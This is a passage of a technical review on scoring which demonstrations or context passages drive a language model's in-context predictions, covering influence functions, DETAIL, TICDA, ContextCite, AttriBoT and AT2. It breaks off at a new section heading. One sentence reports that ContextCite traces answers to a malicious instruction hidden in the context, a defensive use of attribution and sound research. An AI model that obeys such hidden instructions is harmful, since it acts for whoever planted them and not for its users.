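Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions to modern machine learning. Influence functions estimate how a trained model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. They use the existing model to make this estimate because retraining without each example is too slow to repeat for thousands of examples.

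Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j L(z_j, \theta)$ over $n$ training examples. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Give the loss of example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters then move at the rate $d\hat\theta/d\epsilon = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ shows which way the example pulls. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how strongly the data resist a move in each direction.
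2. Multiply this rate by the slope of the loss on a test example, $\nabla L(z_*, \hat\theta)$, to find how fast the test loss changes.
3. Removing an example changes its weight by $-1/n$, so removal changes the test loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_*, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that the test loss would rise without the example, so the example helps.

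The formula is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight. Koh and Liang found that its predictions closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network, the correlation between the two was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

Koh and Liang also calculated each example's influence on its own loss, now called self-influence. It is high when an example conflicts with the rest of the data, as mislabeled examples often do. After flipping 10 per cent of the labels in a set of emails, they found the errors faster by checking examples in order of self-influence than in order of loss.

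### How DETAIL works

In-context learning leaves the weights fixed, so a demonstration has no parameters to move. Zhou and colleagues supply some by fitting a small regression to the model's internal vectors. They justify this by the theoretical link between attention and gradient descent. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model once on the prompt. For each demonstration, take the vector $m_i$ in a middle layer at the last token before the label, usually a colon. It contains information about the demonstration's input but not yet about its label.
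2. Fit weights $\beta$ that predict the labels $y_i$ from these vectors, by minimising $\sum_i (m_i^\top \beta - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$. This is ridge regression. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, and without it infinitely many choices of $\beta$ would fit perfectly, because a typical vector has 4,096 entries and a typical prompt only about 20 demonstrations.
3. Apply the influence function to this regression. With $r_i = m_i^\top\beta - y_i$ for the error on demonstration $i$, $K = \sum_j m_j m_j^\top$, and a star for the test input, the score is, up to a constant factor,

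$$\mathcal{I}_i = (m_* r_* + \lambda\beta)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} (m_i r_i + \lambda\beta)$$

4. For self-influence, put demonstration $i$ in both places. The vectors from the first run serve again, so this needs no further run.
5. To save time, multiply every vector by a random matrix that shortens it to about 1,000 entries. This barely changes the distances between the vectors, and it made the calculation about ten times as fast for a 7-billion-parameter model.

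Without the two $\lambda\beta$ terms, the score is the product of a similarity, $m_*^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} m_i$, and two errors, $r_*$ and $r_i$. It can therefore be negative, unlike an attention weight. Computing the score also requires the correct answer to the test input, because $r_*$ is the regression's error on that input.

### A worked example

Suppose that each vector is a single number. Demonstration 1 maps 1 to 0, demonstration 2 maps 2 to 3, and the test input is 3, with 4 as the right answer. With $\lambda = 1$, the fitted weight is

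$$\beta = \frac{1 \times 0 + 2 \times 3}{1^2 + 2^2 + 1} = 1$$

The regression predicts 1 and 2 for the demonstrations, so its errors are $+1$ and $-1$. For the test input it predicts 3, an error of $-1$. If the loss is half the squared error, the test loss is 0.5.

We can now compare the scores with what happens when we remove a demonstration and fit the regression again:

| | Score without the $\lambda\beta$ terms | DETAIL score | New $\beta$ after removal | Change in test loss |
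|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | −0.50 | −0.67 | 1.2 | −0.42 |
| Demonstration 2 | +1.00 | +0.33 | 0 | +7.50 |

Both scores have the right signs. Demonstration 1 lowers the slope and so harms the prediction, while demonstration 2 helps. But both greatly underestimate the effect of removing demonstration 2. Its removal leaves "1 maps to 0" as the only evidence and reduces the slope to zero. The DETAIL score even assigns the larger effect to demonstration 1.

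The error depends on a demonstration's leverage, $h_i = m_i^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} m_i$, which measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on its own label. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, give the exact effect of a removal when the other vectors stay the same:

$$\frac{s_i}{1 - h_i} + \frac{a_i^2\, r_i^2}{2(1 - h_i)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score without the $\lambda\beta$ terms, and $a_i$ is its similarity part. Demonstration 1 has a leverage of $1/6$, so its score is nearly right. Demonstration 2 has a leverage of $2/3$, and the formula gives $3 + 4.5 = 7.5$. When a prompt has far fewer demonstrations than dimensions and the penalty is small, every leverage is close to 1. The scores may then still rank demonstrations usefully, but their sizes don't estimate leave-one-out effects, even for the regression itself.

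### Tests on digits and text

Zhou and colleagues first tried DETAIL on a small transformer they had trained to learn label mappings from its prompt. Each demonstration was one token containing an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 and a letter from A to E, and the pairing of digits with letters changed from prompt to prompt. In one prompt, which had nine demonstrations, the test image was a 0 and the correct answer was "E". The model answered incorrectly when they removed the five highest-scoring demonstrations, which included most of the zeros, but it still answered correctly when they removed the five lowest-scoring ones, which left three zeros. Over 1,013 such prompts, accuracy fell more slowly when they removed low-scoring demonstrations first.

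They then turned to language models, mainly Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b, with 20 demonstrations per prompt. The tasks were sorting news by topic (AG News, four classes), telling subjective sentences from objective ones (Subj), and judging film reviews (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes). They replaced every label with a meaningless letter, so the models had to learn the labels from the prompt. For Llama-2-13b, changing ten of the 20 demonstrations gave these accuracies, in per cent:

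| Task | Remove highest | Remove random | Remove lowest | Mislabel highest | Mislabel random | Mislabel lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 26.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 17.5 | 38.5 | 56.5 |
| Subj | 57.0 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 38.0 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| SST-2 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 22.0 | 34.5 | 41.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 63.5 | 69.0 | 79.5 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 42.0 |

The gaps are large, but the score has an advantage here because it uses the test input's correct label. When two vectors are similar, the product of the errors tends to be positive if the labels match and negative if they don't, so high scores tend to go to demonstrations with the same label as the test input. With four news topics, only about five of the 20 demonstrations have that label, and removing the ten highest-scoring demonstrations could remove all five. Simply removing demonstrations with the correct label might do similar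 damage, and random removal doesn't control for this.

In a test of detecting wrong labels, four of the 20 demonstrations in each of 100 prompts were mislabelled, and all 20 were ranked by self-influence. Checking them in this order found the errors much sooner than ranking by leave-one-out effects, which did about as well as random checking and took about ten times as long to compute. The comparison is not quite like for like, because self-influence measures how badly a label fits the other demonstrations, while leave-one-out measures a demonstration's effect on the answer to the prompt's one test input. A wrong label may have little effect on that answer.

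Zhou and colleagues also used self-influence to order demonstrations. They found that a mislabelled demonstration does the least harm near the start or end of a prompt, and reordering demonstrations accordingly raised Vicuna-7b's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they chose each task's ordering rule after seeing how position affected accuracy on that task.

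### Choosing demonstrations for new inputs

The strongest test used new inputs whose answers played no part in the scoring. The researchers mislabelled five of 20 demonstrations, added up each demonstration's scores over 20 labelled validation examples, removed the ten with the lowest totals and measured accuracy on 120 other inputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the range of computing times across the four tasks:

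| Method | Subj | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | AG News | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETAIL | 74.7 | 60.7 | 55.5 | 41.2 | 5–10 |
| Nguyen and Wong's sampling | 58.3 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 39.2 | 54–122 |
| Influence on a smaller model's classifier | 55.6 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 36.1 | 7–11 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.8 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 458–1,208 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted to altered prompts) | 66.5 | 47.6 | 43.5 | 36.8 | 245–599 |
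| Sentence similarity | 67.1 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 35.5 | 3 |
| Random removal | 65.4 | 46.9 | 45.7 | 37.9 | – |

DETAIL had the highest accuracy on every task, and only sentence similarity was clearly faster than it. But on AG News, its lead over the sampling method is within the margin of error, and a table in the appendix lists the smaller-model method's accuracy as 41.6 per cent instead of 36.1. The sampling method was also weakly configured, apparently with only one demonstration in each sampled prompt. Absolute accuracy was low too. On Rotten Tomatoes, where guessing between the two labels would score 50 per cent, DETAIL raised the model's accuracy from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

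Scores computed with Vicuna-7b also helped Zhou and colleagues choose demonstrations for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose internal vectors they could not read. Accuracy was 84.2 per cent on Subj, compared with 66.0 with random removal, and 69.0 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 42.0. The average gain over the four tasks was 17.9 points. Reordering the demonstrations added 2 to 3 points when three labels were wrong, but less than 1 point, if anything, when every label was right.

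### Useful scores without an internal regression

A regression on a model's internal vectors can identify good demonstrations even if the model never runs that regression. The vectors summarise the inputs, so any sensible classifier fitted to them will show which labels look wrong.

Several DETAIL results support this simpler explanation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the language model's vectors with embeddings from an unrelated sentence model, the same regression scored 40.8 per cent on AG News, almost as high as DETAIL's 41.2, and 51.0 on Rotten Tomatoes, well above random removal. On Subj and SST-2, the regression with the substitute embeddings barely beat random removal, so the language model's own vectors contributed something there. An equal mixture of the two kinds of vector beat DETAIL on three of the four tasks.

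The scores' transfer to GPT-3.5 is further evidence that they reflect properties of the examples themselves, such as wrong labels, rather than the internal computation of Vicuna-7b. Nguyen and Wong found that the best examples usually differ between families of models, so scores specific to Vicuna-7b would be less likely to transfer.

DETAIL also partly worked on Mamba, which has no attention and which the theory doesn't cover. Removing high-scoring demonstrations lowered Mamba's accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones. But detection of wrong labels was close to random on both film-review tasks, and choosing demonstrations for AG News worked poorly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 2.8-billion-parameter model was too small to form an internal optimiser.

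The theory doesn't specify which vectors to use. In Vicuna-7b, later layers consistently gave good results, and vectors taken at the label worked as well as those taken just before it. This is convenient for users, but it means the tests don't show that any particular part of the model performs a regression. The tests also replaced the labels with letters, and the regression doesn't represent what a model already knows about a task, so the conclusion applies only to task learning.

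More direct comparisons have not found a simple learning algorithm inside language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with actual gradient descent on the same examples and found that the two changed the model's outputs differently. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) applied a fixed rule to transform either the labels or the inputs of text-classification tasks. Llama-2-70B scored above 80 per cent with transformed labels but at or below chance with transformed inputs, although a logistic regression on word counts learned something from the transformed inputs. This is evidence against a general-purpose learner that works on any input, but it doesn't rule out a regression on the model's own vectors, because those vectors may contain little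 useful information when the text is unfamiliar.

Li, Hou and colleagues also found no correlation between how well Llama-2 mapped old labels to new ones and how well a fitted linear model did. This is weak evidence, because the linear model scored 99.9 per cent on average, so its scores barely varied.

### TICDA: regression scores for tables

The regression is on firmer ground in tabular foundation models. These are transformers that take a whole table of labelled rows as their prompt and predict the labels of new rows, without any training on that table. The labelled rows are the demonstrations, and there may be thousands of them. Benihaddadene and colleagues developed TICDA for these models. Like DETAIL, it fits a ridge regression to the model's vectors, but it leaves out the $\lambda\beta$ terms, so its score for row $i$ is

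$$s_i = \big(m_*^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} m_i\big)\,(r_*^\top r_i)$$

where each $r$ now lists the errors for all the classes.

Leaving those terms out matters most for self-influence. In the worked example, self-influence without them is $h_i r_i^2$, or 0.17 for demonstration 1 and 0.67 for demonstration 2. Including them swaps the two values. Benihaddadene and colleagues explain that $\lambda\beta$ equals minus the sum of all the demonstrations' gradients at the best fit, so adding it to one demonstration's gradient cancels that gradient and leaves minus the sum of the others. DETAIL's formula therefore estimates the effect of removing a demonstration and the penalty together.

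TICDA also assumes that removing a row leaves the other rows' vectors unchanged. When Benihaddadene and colleagues removed single rows from tables and reran the model TabICL, the vectors changed by about 2.9 per cent of their length with 512 rows and by 0.5 per cent with 4,096. The change was roughly proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. If this relationship held down to 20 rows, the change would be more than 70 per cent, so the assumption may be poor for short prompts.

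The researchers tested the method on 38 datasets with at most 4,096 labelled rows each. In the table below, agreement is the rank correlation between the scores and true leave-one-out effects. The researchers also corrupted 20 per cent of the labels, and detection measures how well the scores separate the wrong labels from the right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Agreement, TabDPT | Agreement, TabICL | Detection, TabDPT | Detection, TabICL |
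|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DemoShapley, eight random orders | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| DETAIL | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

TICDA took two to three seconds per dataset, and DemoShapley took hundreds of times as long. TICDA's scores also transferred between models. Discarding half the rows based on TabICL's scores raised the balanced accuracy of another model, TabPFN-3, from 59.0 to 64.4 per cent, whereas discarding half at random lowered it to 56.6.

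DETAIL's detection score of 0.37 is worse than chance, as expected if its self-influence tends to rank rows in reverse. But the comparison put DETAIL at a disadvantage, because Benihaddadene and colleagues ran it with $\lambda = 10$, while Zhou and colleagues had used $10^{-9}$ to detect wrong labels. When a table has more rows than its vectors have dimensions, $\lambda\beta$ approaches zero as $\lambda$ does, so at $\lambda = 10^{-9}$ the two methods should give nearly the same scores for the same vectors.

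In short prompts, a very small $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because the regression's errors shrink as $\lambda$ does. The published formula should then give the worst-fitting demonstrations the lowest self-influence, yet Zhou and colleagues found that demonstrations with wrong labels were among the highest. Rounding error might explain this, or their code may differ from the formula.

### Models that predict by kernel regression

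Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested directly whether two table models make their predictions by a weighted vote. The models had almost the same accuracy, 85.4 and 86.4 per cent over 49 datasets. In TabPFNv2, a vote weighted by the attention in one late layer closely matched the model's predictions. When they made that layer's attention uniform, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent, no better than always choosing the most common class. TabICLv2 instead behaved as if it averaged the vectors of each class and chose the class with the nearest average. The attention vote got only 47 per cent right on this model. They present both rules as descriptions of the models' behaviour, not of their internal computation.

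A more certain approach is to build the vote into the model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* introduces KernelICL, which replaces TabICL's final prediction layer with kernel regression on the known labels, so that anyone can inspect the weights. The model embeds labelled and new rows the same way, so a large weight means two rows lie close together in the learned space. On 55 datasets, a version with a Gaussian kernel averaged 82.87 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.91 per cent for a version with an ordinary prediction layer and the same additional training.

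The weights are easy to interpret only if few of them are large. The researchers measure how spread out the weights are by their perplexity, $\exp(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i)$, which equals 5 when five rows share the weight equally. The Gaussian version's perplexity was about 29 per cent of the number of labelled rows, so with 1,000 labelled rows, the weights were as spread out as if 290 rows shared the weight equally. Using only the five nearest rows made predictions far easier to inspect but lowered accuracy to 81.28 per cent.

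Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model with a similar last step, which averages the known labels using attention weights. The company chose this design so the model could handle many classes. On release, the model outperformed all others on a standard benchmark for tables in a single run.

In both models, the weights are exactly the ones that produce the prediction, which nobody has shown for GPT-J's attention weights. But the weights in these two models still don't measure the effect of removing a row, because each model computes every row's vector from the whole table, including the labels. A row with almost no weight can therefore still affect the prediction by changing the other rows' vectors, and hence their weights.

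## Can attribution scores find the one decisive example?

In an ordinary prompt, nobody knows for certain which demonstration a model relied on, because several may serve the same purpose and the model may not need any of them. To test whether attribution scores identify the right demonstration, Ye and colleagues wrote artificial prompts in which a single demonstration determines the rule.

### The add-or-multiply task

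A shortened prompt for one of their tasks looks like this:

> aa → aaaa
> hh → hhhh
> vvv → vvvvv
> i →

The first two demonstrations fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". The third turns three letters into five, so the rule must be to add two, and the answer is "iii". If the third line were "vvv → vvvvvv", the rule would be doubling and the answer "ii". On its own, that line could also mean "add three letters", so the model also needs at least one of the other demonstrations.

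Four more tasks have the same structure, and a sixth is a simple lookup:

| Task | One rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Add a fixed number of letters | Multiply the number of letters |
| Position or difference | Choose the letter in a fixed position | Choose the letter that differs from the rest |
| Verb or object | "True" if the verb is "like" | "True" if the object is a city |
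| Tense or article | "True" if the main verb ends in -ing | "True" if the first word is "The" |
| Adjective or title case | "True" if there is an adjective | "True" if the sentence is in title case |
| Associative recall | Repeat the value paired with the same key | None |

Ye and colleagues wrote 360 prompts per task, with each rule correct in half of them, and ran tests with 10, 50 and 100 demonstrations. The decisive demonstration could appear anywhere except first. If it came first, it would look like any other, and the second demonstration would settle the rule instead.

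They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each task, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on 1,200 similar prompts so that it would reliably use the decisive demonstration. The largest Gemma needed no fine-tuning for associative recall. They left out prompts that the model answered incorrectly.

A method succeeds on the stricter measure if it gives the decisive demonstration the highest score, and on the looser one if that demonstration is among the top two. Random guessing would succeed 10 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively, with ten demonstrations, and 1 and 2 per cent of the time with 100.

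### Which scores found it

Erasure, which measures leave-one-out effects by masking each demonstration in turn, generally did best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt design partly explains this, because each prompt contains exactly one demonstration that the model should need.

Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm did best on most tasks, and integrated gradients did worst on all six. Attention weights generally did poorly. Simply picking the demonstration with the fewest character differences from the test input and its answer was fairly competitive, though the gradient norm often beat it. No method worked well on the verb, tense and adjective tasks. Some methods often failed even on associative recall, where the decisive demonstration contains the answer.

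Gradient methods tended to do worse as models got larger, while asking the model which demonstration had been most helpful worked better with size, especially for associative recall. When the prompt for Gemma-2-2B grew from 10 to 100 demonstrations, gradient methods stayed as accurate or improved, but the model's own choice became less accurate.

Ye and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients fail because the artificial prompts along the integration path may not represent the same task as the real prompt, so gradients measured there may not apply to it. Using padding tokens instead of zeros as the baseline made the results worse.

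The comparison also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. The researchers applied erasure, the gradient norm and input times gradient to the right answer's probability minus that of the rival rule's answer, but they applied integrated gradients to the right answer's probability alone. The line "aa → aaaa" makes both "iii" and "ii" more likely, because it shows that the output repeats the input letter. Subtracting one probability from the other removes much of this shared effect. Without the subtraction, the effect raises the integrated gradients scores of the ambiguous demonstrations.

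Written reasoning made the decisive demonstration much harder to find. When a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reasoned step by step before answering the add-or-multiply task, erasure ranked the decisive demonstration first in only 11.3 per cent of prompts, and the gradient norm did so in 12.4 per cent. The model's reasoning received about 82 per cent of the total erasure score. Once the model has written down the rule, it can answer without using the demonstration that revealed it.

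### When the default rule gives the answer

If the tasks really require the decisive demonstration, erasure should find it almost every time. To see why it didn't, Ye and colleagues removed that demonstration and checked Gemma-2-2B's answers. The model usually fell back on a default rule:

| Task | Correct without it, first rule | Correct without it, rival rule | Erasure ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
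| Position or difference | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Tense or article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |

On the verb-or-object task, the model got every answer right when the verb rule applied, and erasure ranked the decisive demonstration first in 50.3% of prompts.

In the position-or-difference task, Gemma-2-2B defaults to the position rule unless the prompt contains evidence against it. When position is the correct rule, removing the decisive demonstration barely changes the model's output, so the demonstration's erasure score is close to zero.

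A rough calculation supports this explanation. Without the decisive demonstration, a prompt contains no evidence about which rule is correct, so the model's default is right about half the time. Suppose erasure always finds the decisive demonstration when the default is wrong, and picks one of the ten demonstrations at random when the default is right. It would then succeed on about 50 + 5 = 55 per cent of prompts. Its actual success rate was between 50 and 56 per cent on four of the five tasks.

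The add-or-multiply task is the exception, probably because the default there is weak. Suppose the model gives "double" a probability of 0.65 without the decisive demonstration and 0.99 with it. Removing the demonstration lowers the probability by 0.34, which is enough to rank the demonstration first even though the answer stays the same. If the default already had a probability of 0.99, the drop would be zero.

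This explanation fits the adjective task less well, because that task's default looks about as weak as the add-or-multiply task's. The model may have been confident in every prompt but favoured different rules in different prompts, which accuracy alone can't distinguish from real uncertainty.

### Is the score wrong, or the benchmark?

When the default rule already gives the right answer, the prediction does not need the decisive demonstration, so a low erasure score for that demonstration is correct. The benchmark counts this as an error because it defines the right choice logically, as the demonstration that someone with no preference between the rules would need to decide between them.

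But the benchmark's choice also has a causal justification. The fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B answered 98 to 100 per cent of the prompts correctly, whichever rule applied. Replacing the decisive demonstration, "vvv → vvvvv", with its rival version, "vvv → vvvvvv", should therefore nearly always change the model's answer from "iii" to "ii". Removing the demonstration changes only about half of the answers. The erasure score disagrees with the benchmark because it measures the effect of removing the demonstration rather than replacing it.

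A replacement test would suit these prompts better than erasure, but it is harder to use on real prompts, because the tester must know the rival rule and write a demonstration that fits it. Scoring only the prompts where removal changes the answer would be unfair, since erasure would then succeed almost by definition.

Fine-tuning also limits what we can conclude from the results. Each model had been trained to choose between the same two kinds of rule, so the decisive demonstration mostly selected a rule already in the weights. A model that had to work out an unfamiliar rule might depend on its demonstrations differently. Fine-tuning could also have strengthened the defaults. Ye and colleagues found similar patterns in models without fine-tuning, though scores on the verb, tense and adjective tasks were fairly low in those models.

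### A more favourable result for integrated gradients

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reached a much more positive conclusion. It found that integrated gradients reliably capture the influence of individual demonstrations on a model's predictions. Later demonstrations generally received higher scores, which agrees with the position effects found with other methods.

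The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Datta and colleagues tested whether scores reflect a demonstration's influence on the prediction, while Ye and colleagues tested whether the highest score goes to the demonstration that determines which rule is correct. A score could perfectly reflect the effect of removing each demonstration and still fail Ye and colleagues' test whenever the default rule gives the right answer.

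Position can also make the two results differ. If a model relies more on later demonstrations, a faithful score should be higher for them. But Ye and colleagues placed the decisive demonstration at random, so scoring later demonstrations higher doesn't help to find it. The workshop result is therefore good evidence that integrated gradients can measure influence in some prompts, but weak evidence that they can identify the one decisive demonstration.

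### Sparse surrogates

Most recent work on attribution tries to identify which passages in a set of documents led a model to its answer to a user's question. The same methods could score demonstrations, but demonstrations of a familiar task are often redundant, whereas usually only a few passages in the documents contain the answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a simple substitute for the model, called a surrogate, to each answer:

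1. Keep or drop each sentence of the context at random, with equal probability.
2. Run the model on the shortened context and record the probability $p$ of its original answer.
3. Repeat this about 32 times, then fit the linear model

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score.

The fit includes a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, which allows 32 runs to be enough for, say, a context of 98 sentences. If only $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k \ln d$ rather than $d$.

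In tests on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, ContextCite matched or beat scores computed from attention, gradients and text similarity. Attention did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so an attention score that works on one model may not work on another. ContextCite also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the context as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

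Cohen-Wang and colleagues included no few-shot demonstrations in their main tests, though they note that demonstrations are a special case of their problem. Nguyen and Wong fitted the same general kind of surrogate, a linear model, to individual test inputs.

Duplicated information is a problem for this approach, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn. Suppose that a prompt has ten interchangeable demonstrations, and any one of them raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.9. Under random removal, a given demonstration makes a difference only when the other nine are all absent, which happens once in $2^9 = 512$ cases. If we fit the probability directly and without a penalty, each demonstration's weight is

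$$0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{512} \approx 0.0014$$

The Shapley value of each would be 0.07, about 50 times as large, because it gives every subset size the same total weight, including very small sizes. With the penalty, all ten weights would probably be zero, even though the demonstrations together raise the probability by 0.7. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the surrogate's predictions on a few removals that weren't used to fit it, but with so few checks, such a rare case would be easy to miss.

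### Cheaper leave-one-out effects

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine three shortcuts that can make it more than 300 times faster to calculate leave-one-out effects:

- **Reuse earlier work.** Removing a passage doesn't affect the key and value vectors of the text before it, so the program can store them and use them again. In theory, this halves the work.
- **Remove groups first.** The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects, and tests individual sentences only in them.
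- **Use a smaller model.** Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version. Even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT only on questions about documents. Reusing stored vectors should work equally well for demonstrations, since it leaves the results unchanged apart from rounding error. The other shortcuts are less certain to transfer.

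Removing paragraphs first works because a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects, with a correlation of 0.97 in the study's data. Two interchangeable demonstrations violate this assumption, so the program would keep the group containing them but find nothing important in it.

Small models may also be poor substitutes for large ones when demonstrations have to identify a task. Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the best orders of demonstrations for two sizes of GPT-3. Two models could also have different default rules, in which case the same demonstration would change one model's prediction but not the other's.

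Liaw and colleagues instead reduce the number of runs with a mathematically guaranteed method, which needs on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs for a tolerated error $\varepsilon$. They prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better.

The algorithm represents the removal of each part as a variable that changes continuously from 0 to 1. It calculates the slope for each variable exactly, then estimates the curvature by changing all the variables at once in random directions. The curvature estimate corrects the error of a plain gradient score. Where the estimates look too uncertain, the algorithm measures the effect of removal directly. The guarantee depends on stability, the condition that the higher-order terms of this expansion shrink fast enough.

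In this small experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered one question using 12 passages, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers measured that passage's effect exactly and estimated the other 11 with the new method, so the experiment didn't test whether the method could estimate the most important effect. They note that with only 12 passages, it may be faster to measure every effect directly.

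### Learning which attention heads to trust

Ye and colleagues' attention score added up all the weights, including those of heads that have little to do with the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives part $i$ of the context the score

$$\sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(i)$$

where $A_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ places on that part while the model writes its answer. The coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ are the same for every prompt. To learn them, the researchers remove random parts of many training prompts and adjust the coefficients until the scores predict the changes in probability.

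Scoring a new answer then needs no further removals. AT2 performed about as well as methods that test removals separately for each prompt. The researchers tested it on documents and the model's own written reasoning, but not on demonstrations. If applied to Ye and colleagues' reasoning experiment, where most of the erasure score went to the reasoning, AT2 could trace the answer back to particular steps, but finding the demonstrations behind those steps would require another round of attribution.

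Learned coefficients might transfer poorly from documents to demonstrations. In a document, the useful heads may be those that attend to the passage containing the answer. In the add-or-multiply task, the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, and earlier layers may already have passed on the information in the decisive demonstration. Training the coefficients on prompts with demonstrations might solve this.

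The table shows what each method has been tried on:

| Method | Extra runs for a new prompt | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure (Ye and colleagues) | One per demonstration | Demonstrations |
| Integrated gradients (Ye and colleagues; Datta and colleagues) | Several steps along a path | Demonstrations |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Documents |
| AttriBoT | Fewer or cheaper than one per part | Documents |
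| Liaw and colleagues' method | Depends on the tolerated error | One prompt with 12 short passages |
| AT2 | None after training | Documents and written reasoning |

Distracting context is also a problem for any score that averages over subsets, because a feature may help when little else is present but do harm in the full input, and its average effect can hide the harm. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) compares Shapley values with an alternative that takes more account of the full input, but tests it only on image classifiers.

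### Answers the model already knew

The problem of defaults also affects documents. If a passage says that Rome is the capital of Italy, removing it will hardly change the answer of a model that already knows this. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured what happens to attribution scores when a model learns some passages beforehand.

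They fine-tuned three models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on cybersecurity texts. They then took 1,987 multiple-choice questions from an existing cybersecurity benchmark and added six relevant passages to each, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts not used in fine-tuning. They scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods, TracLLM and TokenShapley, before and after fine-tuning.

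The rankings changed a great deal. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3, so for some methods the old and new rankings were barely more alike than chance. Noise may explain part of this, since ContextCite removes passages at random. But scores from the three methods that use the answer's probability also generally fell after fine-tuning, as we would expect if the models relied less on the passages.

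Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful score should stay the same whether or not the model already knows a passage's contents, because the passage supports the answer either way. This requirement is reasonable for a tool that suggests citations but wrong for a measure of causal influence, because removing the passage changes the answer less once the knowledge is in the weights.

They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model already knew. They added rules to each method that treated a low score as a sign that the knowledge was in the weights. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A low score is an unreliable sign because it can also occur when the passage is unhelpful or when one of the other five passages contains the same information.

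In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) aim to find supporting evidence. They study language models that choose from a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Like AT2, their method learns a coefficient for each attention head by predicting the effects of removal, in this case leave-one-out effects. They judge it by whether its top-ranked passage is one that people had marked as evidence.

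On 20 of 24 models, the learned method found marked evidence more often than the leave-one-out scores it was trained to predict. The two did about equally well on questions where removing a single passage could greatly change the prediction. The learned method did better when the evidence appeared twice or the model could answer without the document, probably because its coefficients come from thousands of other questions. It can therefore recognise the attention pattern that usually accompanies important evidence, even when removing that evidence has no effect.

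This might also help find the decisive demonstration in Ye and colleagues' prompts when the default rule is right, though Cheng and colleagues tested only documents. A high score would then mean that the demonstration is good evidence for the rule, but the model would give the same answer without it.

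## Induction heads and function-vector heads compared by ablation

A prompt may have no single decisive demonstration. In 2023, two groups of researchers found evidence that language models often condense all their demonstrations into a single vector that represents the task. Adding this vector while a model processes a prompt without demonstrations makes the model perform the task. Researchers have since compared the attention heads that produce such vectors with induction heads by disabling each kind and measuring what the model can still do.

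### Extracting a function vector

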